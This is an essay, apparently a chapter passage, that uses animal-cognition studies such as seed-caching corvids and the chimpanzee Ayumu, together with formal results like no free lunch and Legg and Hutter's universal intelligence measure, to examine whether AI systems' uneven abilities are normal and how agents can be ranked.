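In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman gave the same kinds of learning problem to goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. He sorted their behaviour into "ratlike" and "fishlike", and wrote that new abilities appear as one ascends "the phyletic scale". William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in 1969 that no such scale exists, and Macphail (1987) recounts their argument in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. The scale is a relic of the *scala naturae*, a ladder of living things that goes back to Aristotle. Evolution produces a branching tree, with every living species at the tip of a branch. Rats did not descend from goldfish, so a goldfish is not an earlier stage of the rat, and neither animal is higher than the other.

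Macphail agrees, although he defends the kind of experiment that Hodos and Campbell attacked. Brain anatomists later came to agree too. In the 1960s Paul MacLean popularised the idea that people carry a "reptilian complex" inherited from reptile ancestors, but according to Scientific American's *One World, Many Minds*, a simple linear hierarchy can't account for how brains evolved.

The argument is about ancestry and doesn't show that all species are equally intelligent. Macphail thinks it reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems, as long as nobody assumes that the other species is an earlier version of it. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Hodos and Campbell, goes further and defends a modified ladder made up of levels of complexity.

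Hodos and Campbell's argument counts against the familiar claim that AI has reached the level of a mouse and will reach the level of a cat next. Mice and cats are not successive stages in a single sequence, so a machine that matches a mouse at something isn't necessarily any nearer to matching a cat.

### Birds that bury their food

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, is probably the best-studied case of an animal with a specialised ability. In autumn it buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in thousands of places and lives on them through winter and spring. Pinyon jays also depend heavily on buried seeds. Western scrub jays and Mexican jays live lower on the same Arizona mountain, where winters are milder, and need their stores less. Balda and Kamil predicted from this that nutcrackers and pinyon jays would remember places better than the other two species, as they describe in *Linking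 Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*.

The experimenters first used a room 3.4 metres square with 180 holes in the floor, each of which they could fill with sand or plug. The birds buried seeds, left, and came back seven days later, after the experimenters had swept away any signs of digging. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays found their seeds more accurately than scrub jays did, whether they had been allowed to use 90 holes or only 15.

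The pinyon jays had put their seeds close together, so they could have found them by searching one patch thoroughly, without remembering much. In a follow-up experiment, the holes were further apart, and the returning jays searched clusters of four holes, only one of which held a seed. A bird guessing at random would make 1.5 errors per cluster on average. The pinyon jays made about 0.75, so they were remembering where the seeds were.

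The nutcrackers might still have been cleverer in general, or more at ease in a laboratory, so the researchers gave the birds a non-spatial memory test. A bird pecked a red or green spot on a screen, went to the back of the chamber to peck a light, and returned to find both colours showing. It earned food by choosing the colour it had not pecked earlier. Each correct answer lengthened the delay between the first spot and the choice by a tenth of a second, and each mistake shortened it by two tenths, so the delay settled at the longest the bird could manage.

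Olson and colleagues (1995), in *Performance of 4 Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests*, tested how well birds of four species remembered the colour of a spot. The species did not differ significantly, and the nutcrackers were among the weaker performers. The researchers then gave the same birds an almost identical test in which they had to remember where the spot had been instead of its colour, and the nutcrackers were far ahead of the other species. If general intelligence or a knack for taking tests explained the nutcrackers' lead, they should have led on colour too.

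Pinyon jays and Mexican jays, which live in flocks, could watch another bird bury seeds and find them a day later as accurately as the bird that had buried them. Nutcrackers, which are more solitary, could not, although they were the best of the three species at finding seeds they had buried themselves.

All this is good evidence for the normality claim, at least among these birds. But the scrub jays and Mexican jays were only less accurate overall, not incapable of the task as a fish is of climbing a tree. They still did better than chance 250 days after burying their seeds. The size of the gap also depends on the test. In *Performance of Four Seed-Caching Corvid Species in the Radial-Arm Maze Analog*, Kamil, Balda and Olson (1994) tested 24 birds, six of each species. Each bird emptied four holes, waited, and then had to choose four new holes from a set of eight, so guessing would give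 50 per cent. After 60 sessions with a five-minute wait, the nutcrackers were well ahead of the scrub jays and Mexican jays. When the experimenters varied the wait at random, the species differed after five minutes and after an hour, but not after three or five hours.

One would expect the reverse from a bird that has to remember for months. Kamil and colleagues suggest that the nutcrackers and pinyon jays learned the locations better at first but then forgot them faster. In *A comparison of four corvid species*, Gould-Beierle (2000) used another version of the maze, and the scrub jays and pinyon jays did better than the nutcrackers. Sharper eyesight doesn't seem to explain the nutcrackers' successes either. In *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids*, Gibson and Kamil (2005) asked birds to judge the distance between two landmarks on a screen, and both kinds of jay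 made finer distinctions than the nutcrackers did.

### Apes and young children

The best-known comparison involving people is a 2007 *Science* study by Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as it moves between cups, comparing amounts and choosing a tool that works. The other six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

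On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent right and the orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right and both kinds of ape only about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have a special set of social skills, which lets them learn the rest of their skills from other people, and not that they are cleverer than apes in general.

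This pattern is more useful than the fish comparison for thinking about uneven ability, because all three species attempted the same tasks and could physically do them. The social tasks may have favored the children, however. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the experimenters were human, like the children. The children could also sit with a parent, while a barrier separated the apes from the experimenter. A chimpanzee that has trouble understanding a human stranger might do better with another chimpanzee. This objection applies less to the physical tasks, and the results on those tasks are the evidence against a general human lead at that age.

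### Failures with other causes

Macphail would have doubted most of these findings. After surveying the experiments on vertebrates, he proposed that none had shown any difference in intellect among species other than our own, and that people are ahead because they have a special capacity for acquiring language. He called this a null hypothesis, meaning one to hold until somebody shows it to be false.

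His reason was that a failed test has too many possible causes. The animal may not want the reward enough, see the stimulus clearly, or have the hands the task requires. Researchers now often call these requirements auxiliary demands, meaning things a test requires that aren't part of the ability it is meant to measure. Experimenters can't make these demands equal across species, because it makes no sense to say that a goldfish is exactly as hungry as a rat. Kamil and colleagues had the same problem on a small scale. They rewarded the nutcrackers and pinyon jays with pine seeds but gave the other two species mealworms, because those two care less about pine seeds.

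Macphail's main example compares rats with goldfish. Rats that have been running for 256 food pellets slow down abruptly when the reward drops to 16, and run even more slowly than rats that only ever got 16. They behave as if disappointed. Goldfish that have been swimming for 40 worms don't slow down when the reward drops to four. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and fish can't.

Bitterman's later experiment undermined this. He trained goldfish to nose a target that showed a line on a coloured background, always pairing a given line with a given colour. He then taught them that one of the lines, such as the horizontal one, meant food, and tested them on the colours alone. They learned faster when the correct colour was the one that had been paired with the correct line, so they had linked one stimulus with another, which is what Bitterman had meant by an expectation. Rats also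 did not show the disappointment effect reliably. When their reward of sugar water was made weaker, they showed the effect in how they drank but not in how fast they ran, so its absence from their running did not mean that they lacked expectations.

Macphail concluded from cases like this that nobody should deny a species an ability until they have searched for it convincingly, which may mean inventing a version of the task to suit the animal. Other researchers had already trained pigeons to stand on a box to reach a banana, a feat that had once seemed to show insight in chimpanzees. Critics correctly replied that the pigeons' task differed from the original. Macphail answered that such differences don't show that pigeons lack the ability, which leaves open whether they have it.

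The weakness of his hypothesis is that it is very hard to disprove. Whenever a species fails a test, someone can suggest a demand that might have caused the failure. Bitterman proposed checking such explanations by varying the suspected cause, for instance by testing the animal at many levels of hunger. If it fails at all of them, hunger is probably not the reason. Kamil used several very different tests to see whether the same species kept doing best, and on the whole the nutcrackers did.

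Even so, the nutcracker results may not refute Macphail. He discusses a songbird and another bird that differ only in learning songs, and says he would consider them equal in general problem-solving ability. He could treat memory for places the same way, and the colour test would support this. But the nutcrackers also did better with spots of light on a computer screen, which have little to do with burying seeds. Their ability therefore seems somewhat broad, though much narrower than intelligence.

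Evan MacLean and colleagues tried to compare species on a larger scale in *The evolution of self-control* (2014), which covers 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, and was then given a transparent one. It had to go to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. In the other task, an experimenter hid food several times in one container, then moved it to another while the animal watched. Absolute brain size predicted a species' scores better than anything else measured, including brain size relative to body size.

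This looks a little like the old ladder, with brain volume in place of rank, but the pattern did not hold up well for crows and their relatives. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens did about as well as great apes on the tube task, with far smaller brains. In the same year Sarah Jelbert and colleagues suspected that birds were failing the task with moving food because they had trouble following a human hand. They trained some New Caledonian crows to follow food as a person moved it, and gave others unrelated training. The crows trained to follow the hand were more likely to pass, though the training had presumably not changed their self-control much.

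### Ayumu and the numerals

The chimpanzee Ayumu became famous for apparently beating people at a memory test. For *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa worked with three mothers and their young at Kyoto University. From 2004, when the young were four, they taught the chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. About a year later they made the task harder by covering the other numerals with white squares as soon as a chimpanzee touched the lowest one. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the right order from memory.

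In the test that made headlines, five numerals appeared for only 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before the squares covered them. At 210 milliseconds, a player has no time to look around the screen and must take in all the numerals at a glance. Touching the squares at random would give the right order once in 120 tries. Ayumu got about 79 per cent right at 210 milliseconds, no worse than with longer exposures. Nine university students got steadily worse as the time shortened, and none came near Ayumu's score. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than adult humans do.

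Matsuzawa also had an evolutionary explanation, reported in Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*. He thought a chimpanzee needs to see at a glance where the ripe figs are and where the high-ranking males are sitting, and he speculated that our ancestors gave up this sharp memory in exchange for language. The story is appealing and fits the fish saying well.

The comparison had problems, though, and most of them were apparent from the original paper. Ayumu was the best performer of the six chimpanzees, while the students had not been selected for ability. His mother, Ai, who had worked with numerals for much longer than the other chimpanzees, scored below the human average and, like the students, did worse at shorter display times. Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials, and each student did one. The most important problem was that Ayumu had practised for a long time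 before the measured sessions began, and the students had not practised at all.

In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) tested whether practice could explain the gap. They practised the task themselves, and their accuracy came to match Ayumu's. One of them had noticed his scores improving while he was still debugging the program. Two university students later trained on the task and did substantially better than Ayumu.

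This doesn't prove that the species are equal. A few determined people and one gifted chimpanzee make a small sample, and nobody has shown that both species need the same amount of practice. Some people who played a public online version of the game did better than the nine students, but its makers still thought that chimpanzees could do better. The practised players did refute the claim that people can't reach Ayumu's level, which was the claim that needed an evolutionary explanation. Elizabeth Brannon of Duke University had already said in Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* that the results pointed to a similarity between the species more than a difference.

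The correction spread more slowly than the original claim. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins admits to writing a 2012 post called "Chimps 1, Humans 0" without knowing that the evidence already no longer supported its conclusion.

Two species can have similar abilities and still approach a task differently. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* describes a later search task in which chimpanzees' working memory looked much like people's. But only the people made the task easier by using search strategies.

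Ayumu's case is the most useful in this literature for the fair-test claim. The students failed in large part because the test was unfair. Researchers learned this by giving people the missing practice and measuring them again, and could not have learned it just by thinking about figs or language. Researchers can match conditions in a similar way when they test AI.

### From a species to an AI system

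Only its body prevents the fish in the saying from climbing the tree. In *That Fishy Saying of Einstein*, telescoper (2014) points out that the mangrove rivulus, a fish, can climb trees, and nobody supposes that it is cleverer than a trout. In Macphail's terms, the saying treats the most obvious kind of auxiliary demand as the normal case. A nutcracker failing to find another bird's seeds would be a more accurate comparison for most of what language models get wrong.

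It is also unclear whether a language model should count as a species or as an individual. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, note that pigeons can find their way home over more than 100 kilometres, but that we don't call an individual pigeon intelligent for doing so. Evolution gave the skill to nearly every pigeon. In animals, we can at least roughly separate what the species provides from what the individual works out. This is harder with a language model, because training supplies both its general abilities and its knowledge of particular facts. When a model solves a problem, it can be hard to tell whether it has worked something out or is relying on a skill from training, as a pigeon relies on its inherited ability to find its way home.

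Experiments on animals and on models also need different kinds of sampling. Kamil and colleagues needed six birds of each species because individual birds vary, and results from one chimpanzee, Ayumu, can't be assumed to hold for all chimpanzees. Copies of a given model are identical, so testing six of them would add almost nothing. A model's answers vary with the wording of the question and by chance, so a careful tester has to try several wordings and ask each one several times.

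AI systems can also change much faster than animals. A scrub jay can learn a great deal, but it keeps a scrub jay's body and brain for life, and its species changes over many generations. Developers can retrain a model within months to fix a specific failure that users have reported, and may release the result under nearly the same name. A finding about an AI system may therefore describe a model that hardly anyone still uses, while a 1989 finding about scrub jays still applies to scrub jays. For this reason, the fish-and-tree comparison gives little support to pessimists who argue that a missing ability will stay missing, or to people who excuse a failure as part of the system's nature.

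The most important difference between animals and AI systems is why their abilities are uneven. Balda and Kamil could predict the nutcracker's strength before they tested it, because a bird that forgets where its seeds are will starve. Failing to find its neighbours' seeds does not harm it, just as being unable to climb does not harm a trout. An AI system's abilities reflect the data its developers had and the goals they chose to train for. People can sometimes make similar predictions about these systems, for example that a model will be good at the kinds of problem it practised on most. But the gaps in a model's abilities are not necessarily harmless, because people use language models for jobs that no one had in mind during training.

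Animals only partly support the claim that uneven ability is normal. An animal's abilities are uneven because of its niche, and AI systems don't have a niche in the same sense, so the explanation doesn't carry over to AI as Bartha requires. Uneven ability in AI may still be normal, but it would have to be for some other reason.

Todd Pettigrew, who teaches English at Cape Breton University, objects to the saying even when it is about people. In *Why we should forget Einstein's tree-climbing fish* (2022), he grants that people have different aptitudes and that a few have real impairments, but argues that the saying treats the lack of a skill almost anyone can learn as an innate limit. Nobody needs a special "math brain" to understand Pythagoras' theorem, he writes, and a pupil who believes otherwise has a reason to stop trying.

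The objection applies fairly well to AI, with the developer in the pupil's place. A developer who decides that a model is a fish and arithmetic is a tree has a reason to stop working on the model's arithmetic. Pettigrew's optimism may not apply as easily, because he is talking about pupils, who all have human brains, and nobody knows in advance which of a model's weaknesses more training will fix. A single failed test would not show whether a model is like Jelbert's crows, which failed until they learned to follow a hand, or like a trout, which could not climb however long anyone trained it.

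## Formal results on ranking agents with different abilities

Suppose a fish scores 9 out of 10 at swimming and 0 at climbing, and a monkey scores 3 and 8. Which animal is more able? Armer would have said that it depends on what you want the animal for, and we can use the scores to calculate how much. Let w be the fraction of the weight given to swimming and 1 − w the fraction given to climbing. The fish's overall score is 9w, and the monkey's is 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w. The fish is ahead only if w is more than 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

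Now add an otter that scores 10 at swimming and 9 at climbing (better than any real otter would manage).

| Animal | Swimming | Climbing | Overall, equal weights | Overall, swimming weighted 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Monkey | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.25 |
| Otter | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 |

Changing the weights can reverse the order of the fish and the monkey, but the otter always ranks first because it is better than both at both tasks. One agent dominates another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. When neither agent dominates the other, changing the weights can always reverse their ranking, because either agent can be put ahead by placing nearly all the weight on a task where it leads. Changing a task's scale has a similar effect. If climbing were marked out of 20, the monkey's 8 would become 16 and the fish would need 8/11 of the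 weight on swimming to win, but the otter would still beat both.

Dominance gets rarer as the list of tasks gets longer. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, one of two agents would lead on both of two tasks half the time, but on all of ten tasks only once in 512. (Scores do tend to move together, which makes dominance more common than this.)

Dominance is most useful for comparing a model with its predecessor. Suppose an old model scores 7 at programming and 1 at remembering past conversations, its successor scores 9 and 2, and a person scores 6 and 8. Ranking either model against the person requires choosing weights for the two abilities, but the new model beats the old one under any weights, so there has been progress. This conclusion doesn't depend on analogies with fish or planes, or on agreement about what intelligence is. However, it doesn't show how much further there is to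 go, and it fails if the new model has got worse at anything on the list.

### No free lunch

People who think every agent must be bad at something sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorem for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They showed that no search method beats any other when you average over all possible problems. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a simple version for learning, using only a counting argument.

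In their example, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number from 0 to 18. You learn that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and you must guess what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers, with about 15 quintillion for each. Most people would guess the rule that leaves every number unchanged, and answer 0. Another rule that fits is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which turns 0 into 9. If all rules are equally likely, the three observations don't help you predict what happens to 0, and every method of guessing has a 1 in 19 chance of being right.

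A learner can therefore do better than chance on some rules only by doing worse on others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that learning can be general only relative to a particular distribution of tasks. That is correct, but the choice of distribution matters a great deal. Of the roughly 2 × 10²⁴ possible rules in the example, only 361 have the form "multiply by one number and add another". Nearly all the rest are tables of unrelated numbers, which nobody has any reason to learn. The theorem gives each of these tables the same weight as a rule worth learning, such as one that predicts the tides.

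Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with a toy version of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed rule and survives the day only if its rule gives the right answer to that day's number. If the original population contains every possible rule equally often, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Real populations don't start that way, because simple chemical machinery computes simple rules more often than complicated ones. Creatures therefore do well in a world where simple rules hold.

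Strictly speaking, past success can't tell us which problems to expect, because the counting argument also applies to whole problems. After any number of problems, every possible next problem is consistent with what has gone before. This is a version of Hume's problem of induction. It is a difficulty for anyone who wants to justify learning without any prior assumptions, but it matters little to someone comparing two accounting programs, who already assumes that next year's accounts will look something like this year's.

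The theorem therefore gives the normality claim very little support. It implies that any learner has weaknesses somewhere, but all of them could lie among the patternless tables. It doesn't imply that a model that is good at physics must be bad at spelling, or that a good swimmer must be a bad climber. The otter is consistent with the theorem as long as it does worse than the fish on some useless problem.

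Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, rely on the theorem more heavily, but they also have a better argument based on limited resources. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Living things face similar trade-offs, and training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. They conclude that we should use different AI systems for folding proteins and folding laundry.

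This is a reason to expect some unevenness, but how much is an empirical question. Learning one task can also help with another. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, state a theorem that learning n related tasks tightens the guarantee about performance on new data by a factor of about √n, so nine tasks would make it about three times as tight. A larger budget can also improve performance on every task at once. And Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system could match the protein specialist if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Its user would still have one AI that did both jobs.

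### Universal intelligence

If every overall score needs weights, perhaps mathematics can supply them. That was the idea behind Legg and Hutter (2007), *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter started from a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

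Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An environment μ is any process a computer could simulate that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all such environments whose rewards never total more than 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on a computer called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

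There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. We mark 58 wrong because we think an intelligent person should prefer the simpler rule, and agents with the same preference score higher under Legg and Hutter's weights.

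The measure ranks specialists sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one environment and a fairly complicated one. A crude program that records which actions have paid off and mostly repeats the best one ranks above it. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. The formula also puts no restriction on how an agent works inside, so it assumes the different-means claim and gives no evidence that any particular machine can do what people do.

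The formula can't be used directly, because no program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Its weights may also be undesirable. An environment that rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down" has a very short program and so gets a large weight, while a hospital would need a very long program and get almost no weight.

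The more serious problem is that an environment's weight depends on the choice of reference machine. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and a machine with chess built in needs a much shorter program to describe chess than some other machines do. Even a small difference in K matters because K is in the exponent, so 20 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter took comfort from the fact that K differs between any two reference machines by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines.

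*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. The paper constructs an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum. On a second reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, the same agent scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. A similar choice of machine can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score.

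Nobody would choose such a machine except to prove a theorem. Allowing only natural reference machines would rule it out, but there is no agreed definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily machines can simulate each other, and found that the calculation had no stable answer. Requiring the machine to be close to a standard one doesn't help, since someone then has to choose the standard. So the ranking of agents depends on the choice of reference machine, just as the ranking in the fish and monkey example depended on the choice of weights. Leike and Hutter call their results "entirely negative", even though Hutter helped to invent the measure.

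They also proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. An otter doesn't dominate a fish, for example, because wherever the two behave differently, an environment can reward what the fish does and punish everything else. In an environment with a trap that kills any animal that leaves the water, the otter loses. Dominance is only possible on a limited list of tasks, and anyone who says that a new model is better than the old one "at everything" has such a list in mind, even if they haven't written it down.

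Hutter has since returned to the problem with Ebtekar and other colleagues. They propose choosing the reference machine according to what information a learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long and complicated for someone who has to spell it out, but for anyone who knows where to find a copy, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. What counts as simple therefore depends on the learner's initial information. This makes the choice of machine less arbitrary for one learner predicting its data, but it doesn't produce a neutral ranking of several agents. A fish, a person and a language model start with different information, so somebody would have to decide whose to use.

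### Generality and average ability

Apart from the problem with its weights, an average can hide how an agent's successes are distributed. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes capability from generality, which people usually conflate. Capability is how much an agent can do, and generality is how its successes are distributed over difficulty. A general agent performs comprehensively up to some level of difficulty. Any agent with limited resources will fail when the tasks get hard enough, and that alone doesn't make it less general.

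Ann and Bob attempt tasks at ten levels of difficulty, with the same number at each level. Ann solves every task up to level 5 and none above it, while Bob solves half the tasks at every level. Both score 50 per cent, but Ann is certain to solve an easy task, while Bob has only an even chance. Dhar and colleagues, following Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, define generality as one divided by the spread of an agent's successes over difficulty. This gives Ann a generality of about 0.32 and Bob about 0.16.

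Their formula should only be used to compare agents with similar averages. Carol, who solves everything up to level 8, gets 0.154, slightly less than Bob, though she is no less general than he is. Her score is lower because the formula adds up the spread of all an agent's successes without dividing by how many there are, and she has more of them. The distinction itself is still a good one, and it weakens a common argument for the normality claim, which is that every system must have strange gaps because no system has unlimited resources. Ann's resources are limited, and she has no strange gaps. Limits explain why an agent fails at hard things, but not why it would fail at an easy thing while succeeding at a hard one, which is what people find odd about language models.

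The weak point is the word "easy", because tasks have to be ranked by difficulty and the ranking isn't the same for everybody. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, and recognising a friend in a crowd is the other way round. If we rank tasks by how many people fail at them, people will look general and machines will look erratic. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources a task requires, but those depend on who or what is doing the task. So this measure also requires a choice that we can't settle by mathematics.

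### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion with hardly any mathematics. They imagine someone who sorts every cognitive task into types, weights each type, tests a system on all of them and combines the results, perhaps with a rule that gross incompetence at something important lowers the total. This "Model X" might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. But they argue that there will always be a "Model Y", about as plausible, that gives a very different number.

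They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. By that standard, people aren't very general either. In the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust, nearly all our plans would fail. They think judging a language model by its performance in a desert without a power supply would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in the sea.

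People who predict an "intelligence explosion" often imagine a graph of intelligence over time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that if intelligence can't be put in a single order, it can't grow exponentially on such a graph. A forecaster can still plot something narrower, such as the length of the programs that a model can write without help, but then has to argue that this narrower measure matters.

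A natural reply is that real tasks are neither unlimited nor equally important. A hospital that wants software to schedule its operations has a fairly definite list of tasks, and knows that double-booking a surgeon is worse than writing a clumsy sentence in an email. With a list like that, people can agree on which agent is better without agreeing on the weights. Suppose three buyers give swimming 20, 35 and 50 per cent of the weight. They all choose the monkey, because it ranks above the fish whenever swimming gets less than 4/7 of the weight. Someone could still choose weights that favour the fish, but none of these buyers would find them plausible.

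I think Chilson and Schwitzgebel have overstated their case here, and they seem to half admit it.

They grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so at least some rankings hold under every reasonable choice of weights. The argument is strong against precise scores and close comparisons, but weak against rough ones. It is strong against comparisons of today's models with people, because the models are far ahead on some tasks and behind on others, and people disagree about how much those tasks matter.

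Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that a bizarre mistake, such as a classifier being fooled by images that fool no human, doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that we are stupid. They also hold that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the wider abilities that such a score might suggest in a person.

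Both points seem right, but how much a single failure matters depends on what has been claimed. The claim that a model is at least as good as an educated adult at everything on a list is a claim of dominance, and one failure on the list refutes it. If the claim is only that the model has broad abilities, one failure weakens it little. If the model is supposed to do the very task it failed, its abilities at other tasks don't make up for the failure. A failure can also be evidence about other tasks if the abilities involved usually go together. This argument therefore supports the fair-test claim less than it might seem to. The lack of a neutral scale is a reason to say which tasks one cares about, but it doesn't make a test of those tasks unfair.

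### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that people are highly specialised and that our feeling of being general is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because we don't have enough memory to search all the possible moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that we are general in the problems we can imagine, but that there are many we can't.

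Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no free lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines", after the idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

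LeCun co-wrote the paper on specialisation with Goldfeder and two others. It came out two months later and answers Hassabis. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were. They argue that with finite memory, time and attention, we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

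LeCun and Hassabis both accept that people have limits. They differ over what to call general, and both standards are hard to use. By LeCun's standard, nothing could be general, because any finite system covers only a tiny sliver of the possibilities, and most of what lies outside it is like the patternless tables. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. An ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could in theory learn any computable rule by trying every possible program in turn, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that.

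Chess doesn't settle whether people are general either, because a general intelligence can still be worse than a specialist, an objection that Fast Company attributes to LeCun's critics. In Hernández-Orallo's terms, losing to a computer might only show that human capability runs out at some level of difficulty, as Ann's does. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that playing chess better than Carlsen is computationally easy. If so, people fail at an easy task while managing much harder ones, such as walking across a crowded room, and our profile looks rather like Bob's. Whether people count as general thus depends on whether we measure a task's difficulty for people or for computers.

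Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to drop the word "general" and measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. They count only tasks that people can do and other tasks that have "utility", which excludes an infinite number of useless ones. This restriction is sensible, and it is also why the no-free-lunch theorem matters little in practice. But they leave utility undefined and say that the choice of definition hardly affects their argument. It would affect any ranking they produced. If two systems each learn some useful tasks faster than the other, their ranking depends on how much weight each task gets, as it does for the fish and the monkey.

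## Correlations among test scores in people, animals and AI models

The choice of weights matters less when the agents that do well on one task also tend to do well on the rest. The fish saying assumes that abilities are separate, so that how well an animal swims doesn't predict how well it climbs. If mental abilities were like that, scores on different mental tests would be uncorrelated. Psychologists have calculated these correlations in people for more than a century, and researchers have now done the same for AI models.

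### How to tell whether abilities go together

Suppose a group of people take several tests. To compare two of the tests, subtract the average score on each test from everybody's score, which leaves how far above or below average each person came. The correlation between the tests is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x and y are a person's scores on the two tests and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If people who are above average on one test are usually above average on the other, most of the products on top are positive, and so is r. It is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising line, about 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

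In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests nearly all correlate positively. He proposed that one quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, caused these correlations. In statistics, a general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

A common way to look for one is principal component analysis. It first rescales the tests so that scores vary equally on each. It then finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation among the test-takers. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance shows how much of the table of scores a single number can summarise. The second component is the best weighted sum unrelated to the first, and so on. (Factor analysis is a close relative that sets aside the part of each score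 that is peculiar to one test.)

The share depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The first component explains 20 per cent of the variance in five tests even if the tests are uncorrelated, because each of the five components then explains an equal share. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 60 per cent with five tests and 55 per cent with ten. Chance correlations raise the share further when there are few test-takers. Researchers therefore shuffle each test's scores among the test-takers thousands of times, which removes any real correlation, and measure how large the first component is by chance.

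### People and other animals

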